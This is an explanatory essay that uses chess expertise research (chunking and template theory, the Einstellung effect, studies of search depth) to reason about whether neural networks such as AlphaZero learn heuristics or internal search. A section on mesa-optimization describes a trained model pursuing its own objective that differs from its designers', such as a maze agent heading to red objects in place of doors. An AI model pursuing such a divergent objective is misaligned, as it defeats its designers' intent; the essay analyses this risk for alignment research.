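# Human expert intuition and deliberate search as an analogy for trained neural networks

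## What is being compared when a network is likened to a human expert?

Human experts make decisions both by recognizing familiar situations within moments and by thinking ahead slowly, a few steps at a time. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use this combination as a model of what happens inside a trained neural network. They want to know whether a network that performs well has learned many rules of thumb or has learned to search for good actions by itself. Chess is the standard example. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1940s, and some chess programs have separate parts that correspond, at least roughly, to recognizing and to thinking ahead.

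### One position, two amounts of time

Suppose a chess master sees a position for one second. Black has castled, and the knight that normally protects the king has moved away. White has a bishop aimed at a pawn beside the king, a knight that can jump to a square near the king, and a queen ready to follow. The master will very likely think of giving up the bishop for that pawn, because this arrangement has led to the same attack in many earlier games.

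This is recognition, the matching of a situation to stored patterns, which brings a likely action to mind without a comparison of alternatives. According to chunking theory, a psychological account of how recognition works, players store familiar groups of pieces as single units. The master may also know the general rule that a castled king without its knight is open to attack. Such a rule is a heuristic, meaning a rule or learned association that takes little effort to apply and usually gives a good answer without search. Heuristics need not involve recognition. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives as examples counting each side's pieces, counting its legal moves and checking who controls the centre, all of which a program can do by arithmetic.

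With ten minutes to think, the master can work through the moves. The bishop takes the pawn with check, the king captures the bishop, the knight gives check, the king retreats, and the queen arrives with a threat of checkmate. The master also has to examine what happens if the king steps forward instead of back, because if it survives there, White has lost a bishop for a pawn. This is look-ahead search, which means generating candidate actions, working out what would follow from each, and choosing by the results. Deliberation is a broader term for all slow, effortful thought that depends on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A master trying to recall how a similar game went is deliberating but not looking ahead.

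Chess players and programmers measure look-ahead in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so two plies make a full chess move. The line with the bishop sacrifice is five plies long. Planning depth is the number of plies that the main line of thought reaches.

The number of possible move sequences grows rapidly with search depth. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people plan, explains that *N* decisions with *K* options at each give *K*<sup>*N*</sup> possible sequences. Plaat gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position, which makes more than 50 million sequences at five plies. No human examines more than a tiny fraction of these, so a master with ten minutes to think still uses recognition to pick out the few moves worth examining and to help judge the position at the end of each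 line. A quick player may also look ahead a reply or two during a one-second glance.

Measuring how much the extra time improves play requires a measure of playing strength, usually the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) points per game on average, so a lead of 200 points predicts about 0.76. Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable, so a program that has only played other programs may have the same rating as a human grandmaster without having the same playing strength.

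### What stands for the expert on the network's side

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, and one such run is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so in one pass the network has the same number of steps available for a trivial recapture as for the bishop sacrifice.

A policy network maps a position directly to probabilities over moves. A program can play chess with this network alone by running one forward pass and taking the most probable move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known policy network, the one in DeepMind's AlphaZero. Given a board position, this network outputs a probability for each move and a single number that estimates how the game will end.

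AlphaZero normally chooses moves by combining its network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that it has visited less often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and the program includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. The program then chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each option.

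Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and they called this selective style arguably more "human-like". The likeness is in the selectivity, not the quantity, since a person examines far fewer than 80,000 positions a second.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) states the usual mapping between expert and network most plainly. The network's immediate choice of a move corresponds to intuition, the tree search to analysis, and training to study. Language models have a second counterpart to deliberation in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem and before its final answer.

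| Human expert | Network | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Years of practice | Training | A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output |
| A one-second glance | One forward pass | The trained network runs once, through a fixed number of layers |
| Ten minutes of deliberation | An external search program or a reasoning trace | The network runs many times on the same problem |

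Plaat compares fast thinking to using a trained network, which takes milliseconds, not to training it, which takes days. His table of fast and slow thinking is less precise, since it puts "train" in the fast column.

The comparison of training with practice is closest where search supplies the examples. Anthony and colleagues built a system that works as a loop. The network plays games against itself, a tree search works out better moves for positions from those games, and the network trains on the search's moves. The improved network then guides the next round of search. (They call the tree search the "expert" and the network its "apprentice", so in their paper the expert is the slow part.) AlphaZero's training follows the same idea. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights *θ* to make this quantity small:

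*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes bad predictions. The vector **π** holds the probabilities that the search gave to each move, and **p** holds the network's own. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's, so that a single forward pass can suggest moves that previously took many simulations to find. The last term discourages large weights. A player who has analysed the bishop sacrifice at length, and later sees it at a glance, has gone through something similar. Many networks are never trained on search results, though. Some learn from records of human games, and others from the rewards that follow their own moves.

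The two counterparts of deliberation, Monte Carlo tree search and the reasoning trace, also differ from each other. People wrote the rules of the tree search, and the network only supplies the judgments it uses. No one prescribed the procedure a model follows in a reasoning trace. The model writes the text piece by piece, using a new forward pass for each piece that takes in what it has written so far, and the text stores intermediate results. If a trace contains look-ahead search, the model has learned to do it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay written in a training programme for alignment researchers, treats this kind of planning on a scratchpad as a more serious possibility than a tidy search algorithm inside the network.

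Most of the argument is about what happens inside a single forward pass. A network could in principle use some of its layers to propose actions and later layers to evaluate them. This is called "internal search", and it has no obvious human counterpart, because a person's glance and ten minutes of analysis both take place in the same brain.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with its own objective. Such models worry alignment researchers because the training algorithm selects a model for scoring well, but the model's own objective may differ from the one used for scoring. Good results alone do not make something an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for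 anything, because its designer did the searching.

Alignment researchers care about the difference because the two kinds of system may fail differently in new situations. A learned response tends to be reliable in situations that resemble past experience and may misfire elsewhere. A system that searches can find effective actions in circumstances it has never met, which is dangerous if it has the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, because both goals fit the training mazes equally well. If it is then placed in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate skillfully to the wrong object. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov shares the view, though only as an intuition, that search is more likely to go catastrophically wrong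 at a given level of capability. Hubinger and colleagues are also cautious. They assume that a searching system will have a coherent objective, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Three claims that the analogy has to carry

Writers use the comparison with human experts to support three claims: that skilled behaviour can come mostly from heuristics, that heuristics and search work together, and that networks will therefore have little internal search. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

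To show that skill comes mostly from heuristics, one has to remove search and measure how much skill remains. An experimenter can cut a player's thinking time, or load working memory with a second task, and compare the moves with those the same player makes without these constraints. With a program like AlphaZero, one can switch off the tree search and let the policy network choose the moves. Because "mostly" is a claim about degree, the result should be a quantity, such as the number of rating points lost within one pool of players. It also helps to include unfamiliar positions, for which the player or network has no memorized answer.

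Neither test fully separates intuition from search. An expert may have time for a little look-ahead in one second, and a network might do some within its layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledges that strong play without tree search could come from a network simulating moves or from heuristics that approximate what a search would find.

To show that heuristics and search work together, one has to study them in combination. This is fairly easy with programs. One can hold the number of simulations constant, replace a good policy network with a poor one and see how much weaker the search becomes. To test the influence in the other direction, one can train a network on the search's moves and then let it play alone. Psychologists can't make such changes in people, so they have to infer the division of labour from moves, thinking times and what players report aloud. They can also model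 the combination and check whether it predicts choices better than either part alone. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one such model, the plan-until-habit scheme, which looks ahead to a certain depth and then relies on values remembered from experience. The claim that heuristics and search work together is the least demanding of the three, because it can be true regardless of how much each part contributes and whether the search happens inside the network.

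The claim about internal search is a prediction about mechanism, so evidence about human experts cannot establish it alone. A chess master with ten minutes to move does search, so extending the analogy to a network requires a further premise, that a forward pass resembles the master's glance at the board and not the longer analysis. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes that comparison explicitly, with a grandmaster who has one second to move. Vendrov reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a forward pass has a fixed amount of computation and memory, and that whatever it uses for search is unavailable for improving direct responses. He allows for exceptions in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Hubinger and colleagues think branching games like chess create pressure towards internal search, because a network without an external search program might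 plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well.

Since Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, finding out whether a network searches requires looking inside it. A researcher would have to find internal signals that stand for possible future moves and their consequences, alter those signals, and check that the network's choice changes accordingly. Finding a signal for a future move would not be enough, because the master who recognizes the bishop sacrifice in one second also has the knight check in mind as part of the pattern, without having worked it out. Failing to find search would also be weak evidence that the network doesn't search if the researcher had looked for only one form of it. The essay *Searching for Search* warns that the space of search algorithms is probably much larger than the familiar examples suggest.

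The meaning of "search" is also disputed. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and he counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. By that standard human problem-solvers are "not very search-like", since they may evaluate a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose usage comes up in the discussion of Vendrov's essay, uses the word more broadly to mean general-purpose search, a process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, whether or not it lists candidates one by one. On this usage human problem-solving is a central case. Vendrov objects that the definition would also include methods for solving linear equations, which compute the answer directly and never consider a wrong one. The reply in the same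 discussion is that methods specific to a few kinds of problem do not count.

The definition of search affects what an experiment on a chess network could show. If the network turned out to compare three candidate moves in its middle layers, Vendrov could call that very little search. Under Wentworth's definition, we wouldn't know whether it counted as search until someone tested whether the same machinery could take in other problems and solve them.

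## How does recognizing a position produce a good move?

A master who thinks of the bishop sacrifice within a second has had little time to work anything out, so the idea must come mostly from memory. Psychologists learned much of what they know about this memory from a task that tests recall rather than the choice of a move. The player looks at a position for a few seconds, the experimenter hides it, and the player tries to set it up again on an empty board.

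### What players remember after five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot used this task in the 1940s to compare players of different strength, who had turned out to search in much the same way. He showed them unfamiliar positions from master games for 2 to 15 seconds. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, a strong amateur, placed barely half correctly.

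Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the task with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames with 12 to 15 pieces, the figures were about eight, seven and four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces from real positions over the board at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

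De Groot's masters had typically placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, compared with 16 for Chase and Simon's master. Chase and Simon attributed the gap to their choice of positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. With nine calmer positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%, and the other two players improved by about 15 points each. The master recognized four of the nine positions, but he recalled these hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%). So he seems to have relied on familiar parts of positions more than on memories of particular games.

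To find out what these parts were, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. They also gave the players a copying task, in which they could glance at the original position as often as they liked. Players seldom left more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, while a fresh glance took about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart in the memory task as one chunk.

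They checked this rule by looking at how the pieces were related on the board. Successive pieces within a chunk defended each other, stood side by side or shared a colour and type much more often than chance. Successive pieces separated by a pause of more than two seconds had these relations at close to chance rates. The frequencies of the various relations within chunks were also similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.89.

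In the middle-game positions, the first chunk the master recalled averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three-quarters of his chunks were of three very common kinds: chains of pawns, the pieces around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. He also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. This was unexpected, because if short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, a master should recall bigger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might group chunks together, or that he filled some gaps by working out where pieces ought to stand. Such guesses can often be right, since de Groot had found that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up an average master position.

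The result for random positions came from only one player at each level, and later experiments only partly confirmed it. Gobet describes a review he did with Simon of a dozen of these experiments, which found that masters keep a small advantage on random positions. After five seconds, masters place 5.5 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the weakest players. Most of the experiments had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably.

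This correction is consistent with chunking theory, even though the master's failure on random boards had been the theory's best-known support. A random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who has stored more groups will find more of them, so the theory predicts a small advantage. In computer simulations, programs with larger stores of chunks did recall random positions better. Rival accounts fit the small advantage less well. If masters remembered only the general character of a position, they should have no advantage on random boards, and if they could quickly store any piece on any square, they should have a large one.

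### From a chunk to a candidate move

Chunking theory uses the same stored patterns to explain how a player finds a move. The player recognizes a group of pieces through a rapid series of simple tests, such as whether a pawn is on a certain square. The tests branch like a botanist's key for identifying plants, and psychologists call this structure a discrimination net. In the theory, each test takes about 10 milliseconds, and the last one leads to a chunk in long-term memory. Short-term memory has room for about seven chunks and only needs to hold a pointer to each.

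The chunk then acts as the first half of an if-then rule, which psychologists call a production. The second half is a move to consider. A position usually contains several chunks. The moves they bring to mind become the candidates, and most other legal moves never occur to the player. In the bishop sacrifice, the castled king without its knight is one familiar group, and the white pieces aimed at it are another.

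The player can now try out a candidate move in the mind's eye, Chase and Simon's term for an internal picture of the board on which the pieces can move. The player recognizes chunks in the resulting position too, and these suggest the opponent's reply. Recognition thus supplies the moves for look-ahead search at each ply.

Masters plausibly recognize positions quickly. Gobet and Simon found that they could place about 70% of the pieces in a game position after seeing it for one second. The recall data support the link between chunks and moves less directly. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions they had shown their master. In 11 of them, he had recalled at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk, so his chunks were related to what the pieces could do as well as where they stood.

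The usual estimate is that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and 50,000 is often quoted. The estimate comes from MAPP, a computer program that Simon and Gilmartin wrote in 1973 to do the recall task with a store of chess patterns. The program did better than Class A players and worse than masters, and Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated to the number of patterns it would need to match a grandmaster. Simon and Chase noted that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

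The psychologist Dennis Holding thought about 2,500 chunks would be enough, provided that a player can use the same chunk for either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions, which keep all the relations between the pieces but move them to different squares. Players recalled these slightly but reliably worse. In another experiment, Pertti Saariluoma swapped two quarters of the board, and recall of the pieces in those quarters fell sharply. Players therefore seem to store location too, which counts against Holding's figure. These results don't confirm the higher figure, which is still extrapolated from a single program. Chase and Simon themselves thought a "modest vocabulary" of patterns could account for their master's chunks.

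### What templates added

Chunking theory predicted more forgetting than experiments found. If a player holds a position only as a few pointers in short-term memory, another demanding task should erase it. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before reconstructing a position, and gave some of them other work in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position had little effect. Players could also view four or five positions one after another and then reconstruct all of them fairly well.

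Part of the explanation could be that masters' chunks are larger than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet and Simon used the same two-second rule in later experiments and found chunks of up to 15 pieces. But an exact arrangement of 15 pieces rarely occurs twice, so a player would need an enormous memory store to recognize many of them. The theory also did little to explain how masters describe positions. They talk about openings and plans, and blindfold players report remembering a position by a sentence, for example that White is attacking on the king's side while Black strikes back in the centre.

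Gobet and Simon's template theory, published in 1996, addresses these problems together. Some chunks develop into templates in types of position a player has studied a great deal. A template has a large fixed core and slots for whatever varies, such as the square of a particular piece or an associated plan. A player takes about eight seconds to learn a new chunk but can fill a slot in about one second or less. One template can therefore represent most of a position without a separate chunk for each variation. Because slots belong to long-term memory, the information in them can outlast an interruption.

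The Dragon variation of the Sicilian Defence, a popular opening, shows how a template could lead to a move. Black has a pawn on g6 with a bishop behind it on g7, a knight on f6 and a king castled on the same side. (The letter gives the file and the number the rank.) Black has exchanged the c-pawn, so a rook on c8 can attack along that file. These features form the template's core. Its slots record where White has castled, where White's light-squared bishop stands and whether either player has advanced an h-pawn.

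Suppose White has castled on the queen's side and has a queen and bishop lined up towards h6. The template brings a plan to mind for each player. White advances the h-pawn to open a file against Black's king, and offers to exchange the g7 bishop protecting that king. Black attacks along the c-file and may give up a rook for the knight on c3 to break open the position around White's king. If it is White's turn, pushing the h-pawn and playing the bishop to h6 stand out immediately. Had White castled on the king's side, the slot would have a different value, and the pawn advance would be less attractive because it would expose White's own king. The master still has to calculate which attack will arrive first.

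The computer program CHREST implements template theory. One version reproduced players' eye movements over the board in considerable detail, and an extended version proposes moves after recognizing a pattern. A related model, SEARCH, adds look-ahead. It uses recognition to propose the moves to examine and to evaluate the positions at the end of each line. AlphaZero's network does the same two jobs for its tree search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* lists three ways templates could help a player look ahead. They let the player store information quickly, compensate for the fading of the picture in the mind's eye, and let the player search among types of position as well as single moves.

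Gobet concludes that template theory fits the evidence best of the four theories he compares. He helped create that theory, so his verdict calls for some caution. But template theory has been implemented as a working program, which makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Gobet complains, with some justice, that the mechanisms of the rival theories are too vague for that.

### Does remembering a position help a player to choose a move?

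Strong chess players may recall positions well because they have spent years looking at them, and play well for other reasons. Holding took a view of this kind. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters search better, judge the resulting positions better and know more. He held that they do not need chunks, since the general features of a position are enough to call up the relevant knowledge.

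Charness tested a chess player known as DH twice, nine years apart, during which DH's rating rose from about 1,600 to just over 2,400. DH's recall was almost perfect at the first test and perfect at the second, so recall scores alone barely reflected his large gain in strength. However, his chunks became larger, he paused for less time between them, and he chose moves faster after considering fewer first moves. He did not search more. Gobet takes this as support for chunking theory, which does predict these changes, but they come from one person.

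Recall and move choice also seem to draw on the same processes. Lane and Robertson had some players judge a position and look for the best move, while others counted the pieces on light and dark squares. When both groups unexpectedly had to reconstruct the position, those who had looked for a move did better. Robbins and colleagues tested players' recall while giving them a second task. A verbal task had almost no effect, but a visual and spatial one reduced recall by more than two-thirds. The pattern was similar when players solved chess problems, although the visual and spatial task reduced their performance by only about a third.

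Chess experts perceive positions differently from weaker players even in tasks that don't require memory. In the eye-tracking experiments in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, experts took in a much larger part of the board at once than weaker players, but only when the position was structured. They also needed fewer looks to tell whether a king was in check.

None of these experiments shows that recognizing a position makes a player think of a particular move. The best evidence for that comes from cases in which the player should not have settled for that move.

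### When a familiar move hides a better one

A familiar solution can keep people from finding a better one, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, after the German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People who had practised one method on five puzzles mostly kept using it when a shorter one was available. 64% of them then failed a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised.

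In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether this also happens to experts in their own field. Chess players don't need practice puzzles to learn a familiar pattern, because they already know many from years of play. In the first experiment, White could win in five moves by a smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White sacrifices the queen and then a knight mates a king trapped by its own pieces. A less familiar mate took only three moves. The experimenters asked 34 players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, to find the shortest win. The players had unlimited time and thought aloud.

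Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only half of the international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the candidate masters did. The players who missed it then received a second version, in which one black bishop stood on a different square and ruled out the smothered mate. All of them now found the three-move mate, so the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it the first time.

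To measure how much the familiar solution had hindered the earlier players, Bilalić and colleagues gave the second version to 24 weaker players who had not seen the first. They then repeated the comparison with four other tactical problems and a more natural instruction, to find the best move within five minutes. The table gives the percentage of players who found the better solution.

| Players | Familiar solution available? | Shortest mate | Four tactical problems (average) |
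|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% (together with international masters) |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% (together with grandmasters) |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | No | 0% | 47% |

International masters did about as well with the familiar solution on the board as Class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the loss at about three standard deviations of playing strength, or 600 rating points. A player 600 points weaker should score about 0.03 points per game under the Elo formula. The groups in the first experiment were small, and two scores of zero don't show that candidate masters and Class C players were equally affected. The second experiment supports the estimate better, because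 its scores match fairly closely at every level and none of them are zero.

In the first experiment, players who missed the shorter mate had looked for it for a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who found it, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. Strong players also underestimated the effect. Twelve of them who saw both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

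The strongest players were best at resisting the familiar move, which Bilalić and colleagues attribute to these players' larger and more finely differentiated stock of patterns. In the tactical problems, grandmasters and international masters thought of the best move immediately in half the cases, against 9% for candidate masters. They were also more likely to find it later if the familiar move had come to mind first. A third experiment, on long-term plans instead of tactics, showed the same difference. Twelve specialists in one opening line saw a position in which a standard plan worked, and then one in which a bishop on a different square spoiled it. In the last position, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did.

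Eye movements suggest how the effect arises. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment that recorded where candidate masters looked while they worked on the mating problem. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter one. The first pattern they recognized was still directing their attention, apparently without their noticing.

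Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same bias in another group of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move until they decided, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the weaker players avoided it, although they had looked at the relevant area within the first second. Players have a reason to reject a familiar move if it loses material, but if it works, they have no sign that a better one exists. Sheridan and Reingold used only one problem in which the familiar move was good, so they have less evidence for the bias than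 Bilalić and colleagues.

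## Do stronger players look further ahead?

The players in the *Einstellung* experiments had to look beyond the first good idea that came to mind, and the strongest players did this best. Strong players may be strong because they look further ahead than others. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1940s, and their results vary with the difficulty of the position and how they measure depth.

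### What de Groot's grandmasters did

Besides testing recall, de Groot gave players an unfamiliar position, asked them to think aloud while finding the best move, and wrote down what they said. His players included several of the leading grandmasters of the time.

Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, summarizes the results for the position that de Groot used most. Five grandmasters mentioned 35 positions each on average, and their longest lines averaged 6.8 plies. For five players from the category below master, the figures were 31 positions and 6.6 plies. Even the grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before choosing a move, although there are about 1.8 billion (35<sup>6</sup>) that are six plies long. The grandmasters chose better moves, took about 10 minutes instead of 13, and familiarized themselves with the position sooner. But de Groot found little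 difference in the overall structure of the two groups' thinking.

De Groot divided a player's thinking about a move into four phases. During orientation, the player takes in the position and notes threats, plans and possible moves without calculating. During exploration, the player briefly tries out a few of the moves. The player then investigates the most promising ones more thoroughly, and finally looks for proof that the chosen move is better than the others. He admitted that it is hard to say exactly where listing moves ends and search begins.

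Players also came back to the same move several times, usually following it further or checking a different reply. De Groot called this progressive deepening. Gobet gives the full record of a player rated 2,001 who worked on the same position decades later. After two minutes of orientation, the player tried several moves, including a queenside pawn advance that he followed for only one ply. He looked at other moves, examining one queen move twice in a row, then returned to the pawn advance, followed it for nine plies, and chose it after 13 minutes.

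The player had mentioned 52 positions and eight first moves, but the pawn advance he chose was poor. White could have won by capturing a knight with a bishop. He had considered capturing that knight with his own knight, but not with the bishop. Looking further ahead from his eight first moves would have gained him little, because the winning move was not among them.

### A small effect on depth

Holding, who proposed the SEEK theory, argued that strong players do search deeper and that de Groot had tested too few players to detect the difference. In 1981, Charness had found that average search depth increased by about half a ply for every 200 rating points among players rated from 1,284 to 2,004. None of these players was a master, so Charness suggested that depth might level off among the strongest players, which would reconcile his result with de Groot's.

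Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. They worked on the same position and had up to 30 minutes. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Level | Rating | Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Mean depth (plies) | Longest line (plies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 2,317 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
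| Expert | 2,101 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Class A | 1,903 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Class B | 1,699 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Mean search depth increased by about 0.6 ply per 200 rating points, close to Charness's figure. The number of positions searched and the length of each player's longest line did not differ reliably between skill levels. A Class A player followed the longest line of all, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions he was reaching, so he kept going until he arrived at a very simple endgame.

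The masters mentioned about as many positions as the Class A players but searched more deeply, because they considered half as many first moves. They also tended to return immediately to the move they had just examined, while Class A players jumped between moves more often. Chunking theory predicts this kind of selectivity.

Searching deeper helped players choose better moves, and depth accounted for about 19% of the variance in move quality. Rating accounted for 29%, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for depth and the number of positions searched. Something besides the amount of search must therefore have helped the stronger players. Recognition is a plausible explanation, but Gobet did not measure it in this experiment.

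Search depth may not increase steadily with playing strength. Saariluoma gave players tactical positions with a ten-minute limit and found that masters searched the most, averaging 52 positions and a mean depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster searched only 23 positions, to a mean depth of 3.6 moves. Two players are too few to establish that search declines at the top, but their results show that a very strong player can sometimes manage with less search.

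De Groot's position may also have been too easy to show how far masters can search. A player who knew enough to judge the resulting positions could establish White's advantage by looking at most nine plies ahead. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that skill strongly affected the depth and speed of search and the number of positions considered. Strong masters' values on these measures were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that psychologists had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search, and that players adapt their method to the task.

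In a later replication, *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested 22 players, including six grandmasters and five international masters, on two positions. These 11 searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still judged that their findings supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Strong players can evidently search far more than his grandmasters did, but many positions don't require it.

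### Does deeper search count against chunking theory?

Holding thought that chunking theory could not explain deeper search. As he read it, the theory explains only why better players think of better first moves, which familiar patterns suggest to them. He also pointed to an experiment he ran with Reynolds, in which players saw random positions for a few seconds. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker players did, but they searched more effectively for the best move. If the positions contained no familiar patterns, recognition could hardly explain the stronger players' advantage.

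Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that Holding misunderstood the theory, in which players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine. A random position may contain few familiar patterns at first but more after a few moves, and a recall test on the starting position cannot detect these later patterns.

Gobet and Simon also answer Holding's claim that chunks are of little use for finding moves because most of them consist of pawns. Chess players care a great deal about pawn structures, which show where the other pieces belong and which pawn moves are typical. Strong players also remember longer sequences of moves as single chunks, so chunking theory also predicts somewhat deeper search. Gobet and Simon complain that SEEK, by contrast, offers no mechanism for the processes it attributes to players. Holding proposed that masters quickly identify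 a goal and search selectively around it, but did not explain how they find the goal or decide what to leave out.

The reply does show that a small depth effect is compatible with chunking theory, but it also makes depth a weak test of the theory, particularly since Gobet added templates. On his account, templates allow deeper search by bringing moves to mind more easily, but they also make deep search less necessary by helping players evaluate positions. Gobet suggests that players learn the moves first and the evaluations later, so search would increase and then decrease as they improve. This fits Saariluoma's results. In the Swiss sample, though, the masters searched deepest, which Gobet explains by saying they were not yet strong enough for the decrease to appear. Because the theory can accommodate both more and less search, testing it requires separate evidence about when each should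 occur.

### A simpler game and a more exact model

Chess is so complex that psychologists have struggled to build models that accurately predict individual players' moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. People can learn the rules in moments, but the game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room to look ahead.

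Their model is a program that chooses moves by look-ahead search and makes mistakes of a human kind. It starts with a value function, a quick estimate of how good a position is for Black:

*V*(*s*) = *w*<sub>centre</sub>*V*<sub>centre</sub>(*s*) + *c*<sub>black</sub> Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, black) − *c*<sub>white</sub> Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, white) + *ε*

The first term measures whose pieces are closer to the centre. Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> equals 1 if a certain feature is present at a certain place on the board and 0 otherwise. The features are two in a row (with or without a gap), three in a row, and four in a row. The weights *w* express how much each kind of feature matters. The factors *c* allow a feature to count for more or less when its owner is about to move, because three in a row lets you win at once on your own turn, but your opponent can block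 it on theirs. The last term, *ε*, is random noise.

To choose a move, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and prunes, or discards, moves whose value is too far below the best. It then evaluates the opponent's replies to the most promising move and updates that move's value, assuming the opponent will choose the best reply. For example, if Black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8, and the program finds a reply that reduces the first value to 0.3, it turns to the second move. This method, called best-first search, always extends the line that currently looks best for both players. After each step, the program has a fixed probability of stopping and playing the move with the highest value.

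The model also randomly leaves out some features at particular places on the board before each search, and they stay out for that whole search. It can therefore miss a winning move or an opponent's threat, as people do. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention.

They adjusted the model's ten parameters to each player's moves. From the parameters they calculated three quantities:

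- Planning depth is the length of the best line when the search stops, averaged over a fixed set of positions.
- The feature drop rate is the probability of missing any given feature.
- Heuristic quality measures how closely the value function agrees with the result of perfect play.

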